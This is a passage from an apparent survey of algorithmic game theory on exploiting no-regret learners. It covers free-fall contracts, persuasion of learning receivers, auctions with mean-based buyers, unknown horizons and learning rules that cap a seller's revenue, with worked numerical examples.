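| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The best fixed contract uses a share of either 1/3 or 2/3 and earns the principal 1/3 per round. The principal can secure this amount against any no-regret agent by paying slightly more than the breakpoint, much as a seller slightly lowers a posted price.

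### Pay for half the time, then nothing

Now let the principal pay a share of 2/3 for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and nothing after that. The agent is mean-based and follows the running totals:

| After round | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Principal's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 833 | 833 | 1,667 |
| 7,500 | 0 | 417 | −417 | 2,917 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | −1,667 | 4,167 |

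A tiny bonus on top of the 2/3 makes the agent choose action 3 in the first half. Once the pay stops, action 3 loses 1/2 per round and action 2 loses only 1/6, so the agent switches to action 2. It keeps choosing action 2 for 5,000 unpaid rounds because that action's cumulative payoff stays above zero until the end. The principal averages 5/12 per round, 25% more than with the best fixed contract.

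The agent finishes with about zero, the most it could have earned by always taking the same action, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 833 because it would have earned that much more by taking action 1 every time it took action 2.

Whether the agent loses under the new schedule depends on what the principal would have offered instead. A fixed share of 1/3 would also have left the agent with nothing, but a fixed share of 2/3 would have given it 1,667. Under the new schedule, half of that amount goes to the principal, and the other half is lost because the agent does less productive work.

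An agent that uses exponential weights is slower to tell actions 2 and 3 apart. With the usual learning rate and a share of exactly 2/3, the schedule earns about 3,600 over 10,000 rounds. But slow learning also reduces what fixed contracts earn, and the best of them earns only about 2,600 from the same agent.

A worker who read the new contract would stop working at once. The schedule works only if the agent judges actions by what they have paid so far, without tracking each contract separately. Guruganesh and colleagues have in mind people such as a new team member or an intern, who learn what gets rewarded mainly by experience. Learning this way seems plausible when appraisal is vague or criteria change quietly, but much less so when a wage falls to zero.

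### Why one switch is enough

After t rounds, the total for action i is

t · (ᾱRᵢ − cᵢ),

where ᾱ is the average share offered so far. The agent therefore behaves as if ᾱ were the current contract. In general games, the optimiser has to steer a state with as many dimensions as the learner has actions, less one. Here the state is the single number ᾱ, and its regions lie side by side along a line.

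Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no schedule of linear contracts beats the best free-fall contract, which pays under one fixed contract for a time and then pays nothing until the end. They show that any schedule can be turned into a free-fall contract step by step without lowering the principal's payoff.

The average share can't jump, so the agent can't skip an action. To get from action 4 to action 2, it has to spend some time on action 3. As in general games, if the principal offers several contracts while the agent sticks to one action, it can replace them with a single contract that is their average.

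When the average share ᾱ is exactly at a breakpoint, a small bonus moves the agent to the more productive action. The principal keeps a share 1 − α of the extra output, so it gains. This rules out schedules in which the agent moves up to a more productive action. Suppose the agent moves from action 3 down to action 2 and later back up to 3. ᾱ was at the same breakpoint when the agent left action 3 and when it returned. After the merging step, the principal offers a single contract for the whole time in between, so ᾱ must have stayed at the breakpoint throughout, and the principal could have kept the agent on action 3 with a small bonus. If the agent starts with action 2 and then moves up, the same reasoning applies to the initial period.

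In the remaining schedule, the agent only moves down, perhaps slowly, with some pay along the way. In any later stretch where pay is positive but below the last breakpoint the agent crossed, the principal can instead hold ᾱ at that breakpoint and then pay nothing, keeping total pay the same. While holding ᾱ there, the principal can again tip the agent to the more productive action, which the agent was using before. The principal does better because the agent stays at the higher action for longer. Repeating this change for each stretch leaves a free-fall contract.

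### Finding the best starting and stopping points

The first contract should be a breakpoint, because a higher share would pay more for the same action. The average share should also end on a breakpoint. During the unpaid phase, each additional round with action i brings in Rᵢ, which moves the principal's average towards Rᵢ. If that raises the average, the principal should continue until the agent is about to switch. If it doesn't, the principal should have stopped when the agent first reached action i.

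A starting action s and a final action e therefore determine the whole plan. The principal pays αₛ for a fraction αₑ/αₛ of the horizon, and its average payoff is

(αₑ/αₛ) · (1 − αₛ)Rₛ + Σ αₑ · (1/αᵢ − 1/αᵢ₊₁) · Rᵢ,

where the sum runs over the actions from e to s − 1. With s = 3 and e = 2, the example gives 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 5/12. If s = e, the plan is a fixed contract. (If e = 1, the formula breaks down, but the plan amounts to paying nothing from the start.) With 100 actions there are 5,050 pairs to check, which takes a computer no time at all.

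Guruganesh and colleagues asked whether an efficient method also exists for games in general, and Assos and colleagues answered with their hardness theorem.

All of this assumes that the principal knows when the game will end, because the unpaid phase has to stop before the agent gives up.

### When both sides gain

A mean-based agent always chooses the action with the highest running total, so it earns roughly what it would have earned under a fixed contract at the final average share. It gains from a free-fall contract when that average is higher than the share the principal would otherwise have offered.

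This can happen when some success comes without effort. Suppose three actions cost 0, 0.1 and 0.475 and succeed with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The breakpoints are 1/2 and 3/4. Either share leaves the principal with 0.25 per round, so the best fixed contract pays nothing and relies on the 30% of rounds that succeed anyway. The best free-fall contract pays 3/4 for two thirds of the rounds and then nothing:

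| Plan | Principal | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing throughout | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Pay 3/4 throughout | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.525 |
| Pay 3/4 for two thirds of the rounds, then nothing | 0.333 | 0.150 | 0.483 |

A share of 3/4 creates the most value, but the agent keeps too much of that value for the principal to offer the share permanently. By ending the pay early, the principal recovers enough to make the offer worthwhile. The agent works unpaid for the last third of the rounds and still ends up 0.15 per round ahead.

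An agent with low swap regret would miss this gain. Facing the same schedule, it would stop working when the pay stopped and earn 0.183 per round. The principal would then get only 0.267, less than it gets by paying nothing, so it would never offer such an agent the schedule. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that, ironically, a better algorithm can leave its user worse off. But the weaker algorithm helps the agent only if the principal is confident that the agent will keep working unpaid.

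The gains can be large. Guruganesh and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the reward doubles from each action to the next, while the principal earns about the same amount at every positive breakpoint. With n actions, the best free-fall contract multiplies total welfare by a factor of order n and gives the agent a payoff of at least order log n. (In the example as printed, the principal earns 2 by paying nothing, rather than the intended 1. The best fixed contract then leaves the agent with zero, and both sides still gain.) The gains persist under small changes in the payoffs.

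In the auction that captures full welfare, by contrast, a mean-based buyer ends with nothing, because the seller can overcharge until the buyer's credit is gone. A principal bound by limited liability can't take money back, so it can only let costs reduce the agent's past earnings. As they do, the agent shifts to less productive work. In the example above, the principal stops at an average share of 1/2 because the agent's next less productive action would bring in only 0.3 per round, less than the 0.333 the principal already averages.

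Guruganesh and colleagues also expect free-fall contracts to leave the agent worse off in many cases.

### More than two outcomes

With several possible outcomes, a contract can attach a separate payment to each, and a linear contract may no longer be best. Dütting and colleagues give an example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7:

| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward |
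|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

The best fixed linear contract earns 3 per round. Paying 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the others earns 3.5, because the top outcome is the strongest evidence that the agent chose action 3. With n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one.

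Free fall still works if the principal picks one such contract and changes only its scale. In this example, the principal can pay 3 for the top outcome during two thirds of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The agent chooses action 3 while the pay lasts and then action 2, and the principal averages

2/3 · 3.5 + 1/3 · 4 = 3.67.

The best linear free-fall contract earns 3.5, the same as the best fixed contract of any shape.

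Guruganesh and colleagues prove that no way of rescaling a contract over time beats a free-fall schedule, whatever contract the principal starts from. They need a different argument because the principal may now prefer the cheaper action at a breakpoint. Suppose part of a schedule holds the average contract on a breakpoint. They compare this schedule with two alternatives, one that extends the holding period back to the beginning and one that removes it and lengthens everything before it. The original payoff is a weighted average of the alternatives' payoffs, so at least one alternative is at least as good as the original. That alternative is also simpler, and repeating the comparison eventually produces a free-fall schedule.

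The result fails if the principal can also change the contract's shape. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a problem with four actions and four outcomes in which no free-fall contract earns more than 0.753 per round, while another schedule earns at least 0.764. That schedule takes the agent through the same sequence of actions and differs only in what it pays. The improvement is about 1.5%, and it isn't clear how large it can be in other problems.

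As in the control problem for general games, a linear program finds the best plan once the order of the agent's actions is fixed. In a free-fall contract, the agent always moves from higher-cost to lower-cost actions, so there are at most 2ⁿ possible orders. Nobody has found such a limit for unrestricted schedules, and Guruganesh and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm, however slow, can compute the best unrestricted schedule.

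### How close to the benchmark

A principal facing an agent with low swap regret can do little better than offer the best fixed contract, as in any game where the learner has no private information. Lin and Chen (2024) quantify the possible gain in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. Their model covers contracts, ordinary two-player games and problems in which the principal knows something the agent doesn't. It assumes that both sides' payoffs are linear in the principal's decision and that the agent has no private information.

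Let U* be the Stackelberg value, Reg the agent's regret and SReg its swap regret over T rounds. For contracts with expected rewards of at most R, Lin and Chen prove that once regret per round is small enough,

- the principal can secure at least U* − (4R/√G) · √(Reg/T) against a no-regret agent, using one fixed contract, and
- it can earn at most U* + (R/G) · SReg/T against any agent, even with a changing contract.

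For every action, some contract must make that action better for the agent than all others by at least G. The optimiser needs the same kind of margin in general games. In the success-or-failure example with costs 0, 1/6 and 1/2, G is 1/12, because that is the largest margin the principal can give action 2, by offering a share of 1/2.

The two bounds are far from symmetric. If regret and swap regret are both 0.0001 per round, the principal in this example can earn at most about 0.335 but is guaranteed only about 0.195. Exponential weights needs about 440 million rounds to bring its regret bound down to 0.0001 per round.

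The square root arises because the agent can concentrate its mistakes in a few rounds. An agent that loses δ per round on average may be making an error of size √δ in a fraction √δ of the rounds. The principal could lose its entire payoff in each of those rounds, so its average loss can be of order √δ. The principal can gain less from mistakes in its favor. Lin and Chen show that a small change in the principal's strategy, of order δ, would make the same behavior a true best response, and no best response gives the principal more than U*.

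### Persuading a learner

In Bayesian persuasion, the principal influences the agent with information instead of money. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver then chooses an action. Suppose a product is good 30% of the time, and a customer gains 1 from buying a good one and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The seller only wants a sale. Its best policy is to recommend every good product and three sevenths of the bad ones. Half of the recommended products are then good, which is just enough for the customer to buy, and the seller makes a sale 60% of the time.

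The classic model assumes that the customer knows the seller's recommendation policy and trusts the seller to follow it. A learning customer doesn't need that trust, because it learns from past purchases what a recommendation is worth. Lin and Chen conclude that a sender can get close to the persuasion benchmark even if it cannot commit to a policy.

The square-root loss is unavoidable here. If the customer is within 0.001 of a best response on average, then by Lin and Chen's formula the seller can't guarantee more than about 0.552 per round, compared with the benchmark of 0.6.

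Low swap regret also protects the receiver if it holds for each signal separately. The proof treats the signal and the action the receiver's algorithm picks as one combined signal. The receiver's play is then nearly a best response to a single, more detailed signaling policy, which can't earn the sender more than U*. The sender's private information therefore gives it no additional way to exploit the receiver, but this protection fails when the learner has the private information, as a buyer does.

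A mean-based receiver has no such protection. Lin and Chen adapt the Top-then-Bottom game. They replace the optimiser's two moves with two equally likely states, A and B, and set the sender's payoff to 0 when the receiver plays Mid in state B. The sender's benchmark is 0. The sender uses signal 1 only in state A for the first half of the game and only in state B for the second half. After the switch, as in the original game, the receiver answers signal 1 with Right rather than Mid, which earns the sender 2.

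The sender also needs a signal for the remaining rounds. In the published proof, the sender reverses the meaning of signal 2 at the same time. With the payoffs as printed, the sender would then lose 2 each time the receiver played Mid in state A, which would cancel the whole gain. The sender can avoid this by saving a third signal for state A in the second half. With a payoff of 0.1 for Left in state A, the sender then averages about 0.45 per round.

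### Hidden types, teams and trained agents

Guruganesh and colleagues left open what the best schedule is when the learning agent has a hidden type, such as a private cost of effort, or when a team of agents learns together. Much of the work since then has instead studied how the principal learns.

Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, consider a principal who doesn't know how costly effort is to the agent. If the cost can change arbitrarily from round to round, the principal's regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), and no algorithm can improve on that rate. If the cost stays the same, regret falls to order √T. The principal narrows down the cost by binary search, then settles on a contract slightly more generous than its estimate calls for. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, regret is 10,000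 when the cost can change and 1,000 when it is fixed.

A principal that knows nothing about how agents respond may be unable to learn what to offer. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the principal's regret must then grow in proportion to T. The principal can learn under mild assumptions, such as that agents usually pick the action that has done best so far. This assumption is close to the mean-based property, which also lets a principal exploit an agent.

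*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies a principal and several agents that all learn by policy gradient, a method that gradually adjusts behavior in the direction that has raised rewards. According to the paper, the principal should not be allowed to respond perfectly to the agents' current behavior, because it would cut their share to zero at once, before they had learned to reject such contracts. A free-fall contract also drops pay to zero, but only after a period of paying the agent. Even when both sides learn at a similar pace, a principal that cares only about its own earnings may leave the agents with almost nothing. The paper therefore proposes adding the agents' welfare, or a penalty for inequality, to the principal's objective.

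In other models, the agent's work changes the situation it faces next, as in reinforcement learning. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent sees the current state and contract before it acts. An agent trained to respond to the current contract has no reason to keep working when the pay drops to zero, so a free-fall schedule should fail against it unless its training included no zero-pay contracts.

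Experiments with language models have so far tested an easier case, in which the agent's behavior is fixed. In one experiment in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), which paired two small Llama models, a principal chose among 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes of mathematics problems and settled on one close to the theoretical best. The agent had already finished training, so the principal had no learning to exploit.

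## Planning when the horizon, the values or the learning rule is unknown

The free-fall contract and the auction schedules work as planned only if the optimiser knows the horizon. The auction schedules also require that values come from one unchanging distribution and that the buyer weights all past rounds equally. If an assumption is wrong, the optimiser can earn less than it would have with a fixed contract or price.

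### An uncertain end date

In the contract example with costs 0, 1/6 and 1/2, the best fixed contract earns 1/3 per round. Paying a share of 2/3 for half the game and then nothing earns 5/12. Suppose the principal plans for 10,000 rounds, but the game ends at another time:

| Game ends after round | Average profit if pay never resumes | Average profit if the principal offers 1/3 from round 10,000 |
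|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 7,500 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
| 10,000 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 12,500 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 20,000 | 0.208 | 0.375 |

If play ends early, the principal loses only its extra profit, because a share of 2/3 is itself one of the best fixed contracts. An overrun is more harmful, because after round 10,000 the average share drops below 1/3 and the agent stops working. The principal can see this, since successes stop, but it has to react quickly. If it waits until round 12,500, the agent stays idle for another 1,250 rounds even if the principal offers it the whole reward from then on.

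An early end can also hurt the principal if the contract used in the paid phase is poor in itself. In the earlier example where both sides gained, the principal earns 0.25 per round while it pays, compared with 0.3 from never paying. Its total earnings catch up only after five sixths of the planned horizon.

The two-phase auction, which gives the item away for half the game and then charges 1, also loses the most if the game ends early. It has earned nothing by halfway, and it overtakes the best fixed price only at round 6,667 of 10,000. If the game runs long, the auction does no worse than the best fixed price in the extra rounds, because the buyer still pays 1 whenever its value is 1.

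Guruganesh and colleagues were the first to study an unknown horizon for an optimiser facing a learner. In their model, the game may end anywhere between T and γT, and the principal wants to earn at least 1 + ε times the profit of the best fixed linear contract wherever it ends. They prove two results:

- For any ε > 0, no plan can guarantee this once γ is large enough, even if the principal randomizes.
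- For any γ, some plan guarantees it for some ε > 0, provided that a changing contract beats the best fixed one when the end is known.

The first proof measures how much the principal can still gain by letting the average share fall. In the example, if the average share after t rounds is ᾱ, between 1/3 and 2/3, the principal can stop paying until it reaches 1/3. This takes (3ᾱ − 1) · t rounds, each worth 1/6 more than under the best fixed contract, so the possible gain is

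t · (ᾱ − 1/3)/2.

Divided by t, this potential is never more than 1/6. To keep a lead that grows in proportion to t, the principal has to let the potential fall by a fixed amount every time the elapsed time doubles, and eventually none is left. In general, the guarantee is impossible once

γ > exp(ψ/(εR)),

where ψ is the highest potential and R is the profit per round from the best fixed contract. In the example, ψ/R is 1/2. A 10% advantage therefore can't last over a range wider than a factor of about 148.

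For the second result, the principal can use a free-fall contract and then return to the best fixed contract if the average share has not fallen below that contract's share. Otherwise, it can choose at random among free-fall contracts aimed at different end dates. A contract aimed at a late date does no harm if the game ends early, because it pays like the best fixed contract until then.

Suppose the game in the example may end anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 rounds. The principal can offer 2/3 until round 6,667, nothing until round 13,333 and 1/3 after that. It then averages at least 0.389 whenever the game ends, which is 16.7% more than the best fixed contract, compared with 25% more if it knows when the game will end. The best advantage it can guarantee in this example without randomization is 1/(2(1 + γ)), where γ is the ratio of the longest possible game to the shortest. If the game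 may last up to 100 times the minimum, that advantage is only 0.5%.

Randomizing helps a great deal over such a wide range. If the minimum is 10,000 rounds, the principal can draw the length of the paid phase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds, with each doubling of the length equally likely. When the average share reaches 1/3, the principal starts offering 1/3. Its expected advantage is then at least 4.3% at every possible end time, and the general bound rules out more than about 11%.

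### Values in an arbitrary order

The auction that captures nearly full welfare does not need to know the distribution of values, but it does need one to exist. It recovers the cost of free items in later rounds, so it relies on the same values coming up again. In the 22-option schedule, a buyer with value 1/2 prefers an option that is currently free in about 4,560 of 10,000 rounds. If its value is 1/2 in exactly those rounds and 0 in all others, it receives items worth about 2,280 and pays nothing. (This assumes that the buyer updates its totals for every possible value in every round.)

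Deng and colleagues solve this by making the buyer pay close to its current value in almost every round, so that the order of the values no longer matters. In their simplest version, the buyer's value is either 1 or 2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, one permanent option always delivers the item for 1.8. The other 22 options are temporary and open one after another. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the first of these opens at round 1,000. It is free for 11 rounds, then costs 1 for the next 89 and 2 for the last 11.

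When the buyer's value is 1, the temporary option's total rises to 11, stays there while the price is 1, and returns to zero by the time the next option opens. Every other option has a total of zero or less, so the buyer pays 1 for most of the time the temporary option is open. When the buyer's value is 2, the permanent option already has a total of 200 by round 1,000. The temporary option's total never exceeds 111, so the buyer keeps paying 1.8.

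The general version works for any values between 0 and 1, even if an adversary chooses them in response to past play. Revenue falls short of welfare by at most order εT, and the seller needs on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε³ options. Because the loss is a fraction of T rather than of welfare, the guarantee is weak when most items are nearly worthless to the buyer. To stop buyers from choosing an option too soon, the seller at first charges those who choose it without delivering anything, and few advertisers would accept such a menu.

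The method also needs a very long game. In the two-value example, the option that should win at a value of 1 leads by only 11 in 10,000 rounds. The mean-based bound for exponential weights doesn't guarantee that the buyer will respond to the first temporary option's lead unless the game lasts about 100 million rounds.

A short menu can't bring revenue close to welfare both for a buyer who always has value 1 and for one who always has value H, because the two pay the same price for the same option. If K options together collect nearly everything from the value-1 buyer, at least one of them must bring in about T/K. The value-H buyer could use that option over the same rounds and keep a surplus of about (H − 1) · T/K, so K must be large to keep that surplus small relative to welfare.

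Without overbidding, much less of the welfare is within reach. The falling reserve that requires only the range of values still assumes a fixed distribution. If values between 1 and H can arrive in any order, Deng and colleagues instead use a second-price auction with a random reserve. The reserve is at most r with probability (1 + ln r)/(1 + ln H). Bidding truthfully is best, and a buyer with value v pays

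v/(1 + ln H)

on average in every round. If H is one million, this is 6.8% of welfare. Their falling reserve, with its settings tuned for that range, guarantees about 13% under any fixed distribution. The random reserve gains nothing from the fact that the buyer learns, since it would earn the same from a rational buyer.

### A designer who also has to learn

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) studies a principal and an agent who both start without a probability distribution for the state of the world. The agent sees the principal's current policy before it responds, so, unlike a buyer, it doesn't have to learn the rules. Both sides learn about the state, which they see at the end of each round. The states may come in any sequence. The principal aims only to do about as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, given how the agent would have responded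 to that policy.

The running example is a persuasion problem, like the seller's product recommendations. A drug company designs trials, and a regulator approves recommended drugs only if at least half of them are good. If a third of all drugs are good and both sides know it, the company's best trial recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones, and the regulator approves two thirds of all drugs.

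If the company has to forecast the share of good drugs, a small error can make this trial fail. If the true share is 32% instead of a third, only 48.5% of recommended drugs are good, and a regulator who knows this rejects them all. Recommending 40% of the bad drugs instead of half prevents this. The regulator then approves 59% of drugs when the share is 32%, and 60% when it is a third. The mechanism of Camara and colleagues leaves a similar margin for error. It makes calibrated forecasts, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It also chooses a policy that works even if the agent's response is slightly wrong.

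Camara and colleagues' mechanism ignores the agent's past responses, so the agent has no reason to respond badly now to get better policies later. But an agent with private information can still have low ordinary regret while using that information only when it likes the principal's policy. To rule this out, they assume low *counterfactual internal regret*, which requires the agent to do well relative to all the information that its behavior would have revealed under other policies.

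The guarantee improves very slowly with time. If the agent knows no more than the principal and has negligible regret, the best settings give a bound on the principal's regret per round of order T^(−1/24) with two states and T^(−1/152) with ten. Ignoring constant factors, the two-state bound is still 0.56 after a million rounds. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) also describes the mechanism as reasonable only for very small numbers of states, and says that some of its assumptions about how the agent breaks ties are restrictive.

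### Finding out how the learner responds

An optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can look for its best fixed strategy by holding one strategy until the learner settles on a reply, recording that reply and then trying another. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* shows that this works against any no-regret learner, as long as each relevant reply is best for more than a tiny range of strategies. The time it takes depends on the learner's memory.

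If the learner has low regret on every stretch of rounds, each trial can be short, and the total time grows only polynomially with the number of trials. Against other no-regret learners, a trial may have to be long enough to outweigh all the rounds before it. If the first trial takes 100 rounds and each later one must last as long as all earlier ones together, twenty trials take about 52 million rounds, compared with 2,000 if every trial takes 100.

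The paper also constructs games in which this difference is unavoidable. In these games, an optimiser can learn its best fixed strategy in polynomial time against any learner with low swap regret, but needs exponential time against a particular mean-based learner. The learner has safe actions that do reasonably well against a mixture of the optimiser's past moves and give the optimiser nothing. The optimiser therefore has to repeat a move until it dominates the record to see the learner's true best reply to it. An informed optimiser can exploit a learner's reliance on cumulative past payoffs, but the same reliance makes it harder for an uninformed optimiser to find out what to do.

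The learner may also have chosen its algorithm with possible optimisers in mind. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a learner that knows its own payoffs but only the probabilities of several possible payoff tables for the optimiser. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the optimiser studies it and plays a best response. The paper gives an efficient way to compute the learner's best no-regret algorithm. This algorithm has a pattern of joint play for each kind of optimiser and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the optimiser departs from that pattern. A plan designed for a mean-based learner would probably trigger the switch, after which the optimiser could earn no more than its Stackelberg value per round.

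### One auction for different kinds of buyer

A seller who doesn't know how a buyer will bid could use an auction that works reasonably well for every kind of buyer. Tailoring auctions to individual buyers may be illegal, and buyers can change how they bid. Agrawal and colleagues therefore design a single auction for buyers who consider only the current round, buyers who plan ahead, and learners with low ordinary regret or low policy regret.

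While the buyer is in good standing, the seller accepts any bid and charges the amount bid. The buyer starts in good standing and keeps it as long as its accepted bids average at least (1 − ε) times its mean value. If it loses good standing, it can win only by bidding at least the best fixed price, and even then it wins only with probability ρ. A win restores its good standing and clears its record.

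In the running example with values 1/4, 1/2 and 1, suppose that ε = 0.2 and ρ = 1/9. A buyer who plans even one round ahead keeps its average bid at 0.4 or more, because if it lost its good standing it would also lose most of the items that follow. A learner with low policy regret also accounts for this loss, and the seller earns at least 0.4 per round from either buyer.

An ordinary no-regret learner ignores how its bids affect its standing. While in good standing, it finds that a bid of 0 wins as surely as any other, so it takes one item for free and loses its good standing. It then has to bid the fixed price until it wins again. The seller is guaranteed only 0.025 per round from either this learner or a buyer who ignores the future.

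A fixed price would earn about 0.25 from all of these buyers. Judging by the guarantees, the robust auction does better only if more than 60% of buyers consider future consequences. A higher ε improves the worst case but lowers the revenue from buyers who look ahead. Agrawal and colleagues prove that some trade-off is unavoidable, because for some distribution, an auction that secures a share ε of the Myerson revenue from short-sighted buyers can't secure more than 1 − ε/2 of the mean value from those who look ahead. *Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers* (2019) extends the approach to several buyers in an unknown mixture.

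### Buyers that forget

A buyer that gives old rounds less weight pays less under the two-phase auction, as it does under the 22-option schedule. Suppose the buyer multiplies its totals by 1 − 1/W after each round, so that its memory fades over about W rounds. After a long free phase, its total for buying at value v is about vW. When the price rises to 1, it keeps buying for another

W · ln(1/(1 − v))

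rounds. With W = 1,000, this is about 290 rounds at a value of 1/4 and 690 at a value of 1/2.

A restart has a similar effect. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* mentions doubling methods as a standard way for a learner to keep regret low without knowing the horizon. One such method restarts the algorithm at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the last restart before the price rise is at round 4,096, so the buyer remembers only 904 free rounds when the seller starts charging.

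| Buyer's memory | Stops buying at value 1/4 | Stops buying at value 1/2 | Revenue over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 6,667 | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| Fades over 1,000 rounds | 5,286 | 5,690 | 1,565 |
| Restarts at every doubling | 5,301 | 5,904 | 1,627 |
| Restarts when the price rises | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

These figures assume a sale in every paid round in which the value is 1, which requires a price slightly below 1. The best fixed price earns 2,500 from any of these buyers. The two-phase auction beats that only if a fading memory spans at least about 6,700 rounds, or two thirds of the game. The buyer that restarts at every doubling still has low regret, so the seller cannot conclude from low regret that the plan will work.

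The seller can't tell the four buyers apart during the free phase, because they all take every item. After the price rises, a forgetful buyer soon buys in only a quarter of rounds. By then the seller has already given away 5,000 items, which would have brought in about 1,250 at the best fixed price. A short trial run loses less revenue but also gives the seller less information, because over 200 rounds a buyer whose memory lasts 1,000 rounds behaves much like one that never forgets.

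If the seller knows when the buyer restarts, it can run a whole two-phase auction between restarts. If the buyer restarts every 1,000 rounds, the seller would give the item away for 500 rounds and charge 1 for the next 500, and in principle still earn 3,333 in total. Real algorithms respond less sharply to the smaller totals in such short auctions, so the actual gain would be lower.

A principal using the free-fall contract has less at stake. An agent whose memory fades over 1,000 rounds stops working about 690 rounds after the pay ends, instead of 5,000. But by then the principal has already earned as much from the paid phase as the best fixed contract would have earned over the same rounds. If the principal notices that successes have stopped and offers a share of 1/3 from then on, it ends with about 3,450, compared with 3,333 from a fixed contract.

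## Learning rules that hold the seller to the one-shot benchmark

A buyer can keep its regret low without letting the seller earn more than the Myerson revenue. One way is to compare what it earned at each value with what it would have earned by bidding as it does at lower values.

### Imitating lower values

Braverman and colleagues build this comparison into the learning rule. The buyer runs a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each of its m possible values. The copy for vᵢ chooses among the bids on the menu and i − 1 extra options, one for each lower value. If it chooses the option for vⱼ, the buyer bids as it would at vⱼ, consulting the copy for vⱼ without updating it. That copy may choose the option for a still lower value, but the copy for the lowest value can choose only bids, so the buyer reaches a bid after consulting at most m copies. The buyer then updates only the copy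 for its true value, and to do so it needs to see only the outcome of the bid it made.

In the two-phase auction, the buyer stops at round 2T/3 when its value is 1/4, and the copy for a value of 1/2 has these running totals:

| Option | Total at T/2 | Total at 2T/3 | Total at T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bid 1 | T/4 | T/6 | 0 |
| Bid as at value 1/4 | T/4 | T/6 | T/6 |

After 2T/3 the third option takes the lead, and the buyer pays only at a value of 1. The seller collects T/6 between T/2 and 2T/3, when the buyer pays at every value, and T/12 in the last third. (As before, this takes a price slightly below 1.) Revenue falls from T/3 to T/4, the same as with the best fixed price. Half of the seller's loss goes to the buyer, and the other half is value lost because more items go unsold.

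The 22-option schedule does even worse. At values of 1/2 and 1, the buyer learns to bid as it does at 1/4, so it pays in only about 2,260 of 10,000 rounds whatever its value. The seller earns about 0.23 per round instead of 0.45, less than it would from a fixed price.

### Why the truthfulness constraints return

Let xᵢ be the average probability that the buyer gets the item when its value is vᵢ, and rᵢ its average payment. The copy for vᵢ has no regret towards imitating a lower value vⱼ or towards bidding zero. Apart from terms that vanish as T grows, this means

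vᵢxᵢ − rᵢ ≥ vᵢxⱼ − rⱼ for all j < i, and vᵢxᵢ − rᵢ ≥ 0.

The right side of the first condition equals (vᵢ − vⱼ) · xⱼ + uⱼ, so the imitation options restore the uⱼ term that the linear program for the never-overbidding buyer omits.

Suppose the seller instead holds a single sale with one lottery ticket per value. Ticket i costs rᵢ and wins the item with probability xᵢ. A buyer with value vᵢ has no reason to take a ticket meant for a lower value. The buyer might prefer one meant for a higher value, but the seller can withdraw any ticket that costs less than a ticket for some lower value, and then switching to a higher value's ticket never reduces revenue. The single sale therefore earns at least as much as the long schedule earned per round, and by Myerson's theorem it earns at most Mye(D).

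To absorb the vanishing terms, the proof gives each ticket a small discount, which is larger for higher values. The result is

revenue ≤ Mye(D) · T + mδ/q_min,

where δ is each copy's regret bound and q_min is the probability of the rarest value. For the two-phase auction with exponential weights, the last term is about 0.28 per round at 10,000 rounds, which makes the limit useless, and about 0.028 at a million.

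If several buyers compete, each copy must also be able to imitate the copies for higher values. Copies can then refer to each other in a circle, but each picks an actual bid some of the time, so the buyer eventually reaches one. When all buyers learn this way, the seller can do no better than run Myerson's optimal one-shot auction for that group in every round.

The method is best suited to a buyer with few possible values. If values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the buyer must sort them into m groups. Kumar and colleagues calculate that, over T rounds, the best m is of order T^(1/8), which gives regret of order T^(7/8). Ignoring constant factors, a buyer with a million rounds would use five or six groups, and the regret bound would still be 0.18 per round.

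### One bidding rule for all values

Kumar and colleagues replace the separate copies with one algorithm that adjusts the whole bidding rule at once. They use the fact that, under at least one optimal bidding rule, the buyer never bids less when their value is higher. The share of the value distribution assigned to each bid fully describes such a rule.

Suppose bids are multiples of a step d, so that bⱼ = j · d for j from 0 to K. Let sⱼ be the probability that the buyer's value leads it to bid bⱼ or more. For example, if d = 1/4, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer bids 1/4 when its value is at least 0.3 but below 0.5, and 1/2 when its value is at least 0.5, then s₁ = 0.7 and s₂ = 0.5.

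In a first-price auction where bᵢ is the lowest winning bid, the buyer wins with probability sᵢ. Let w be the lowest value at which it wins. Every winning bid pays at least bᵢ, plus one more step for each higher bid level it reaches, so expected revenue is

R = bᵢsᵢ + d · Σ_{j>i} sⱼ.

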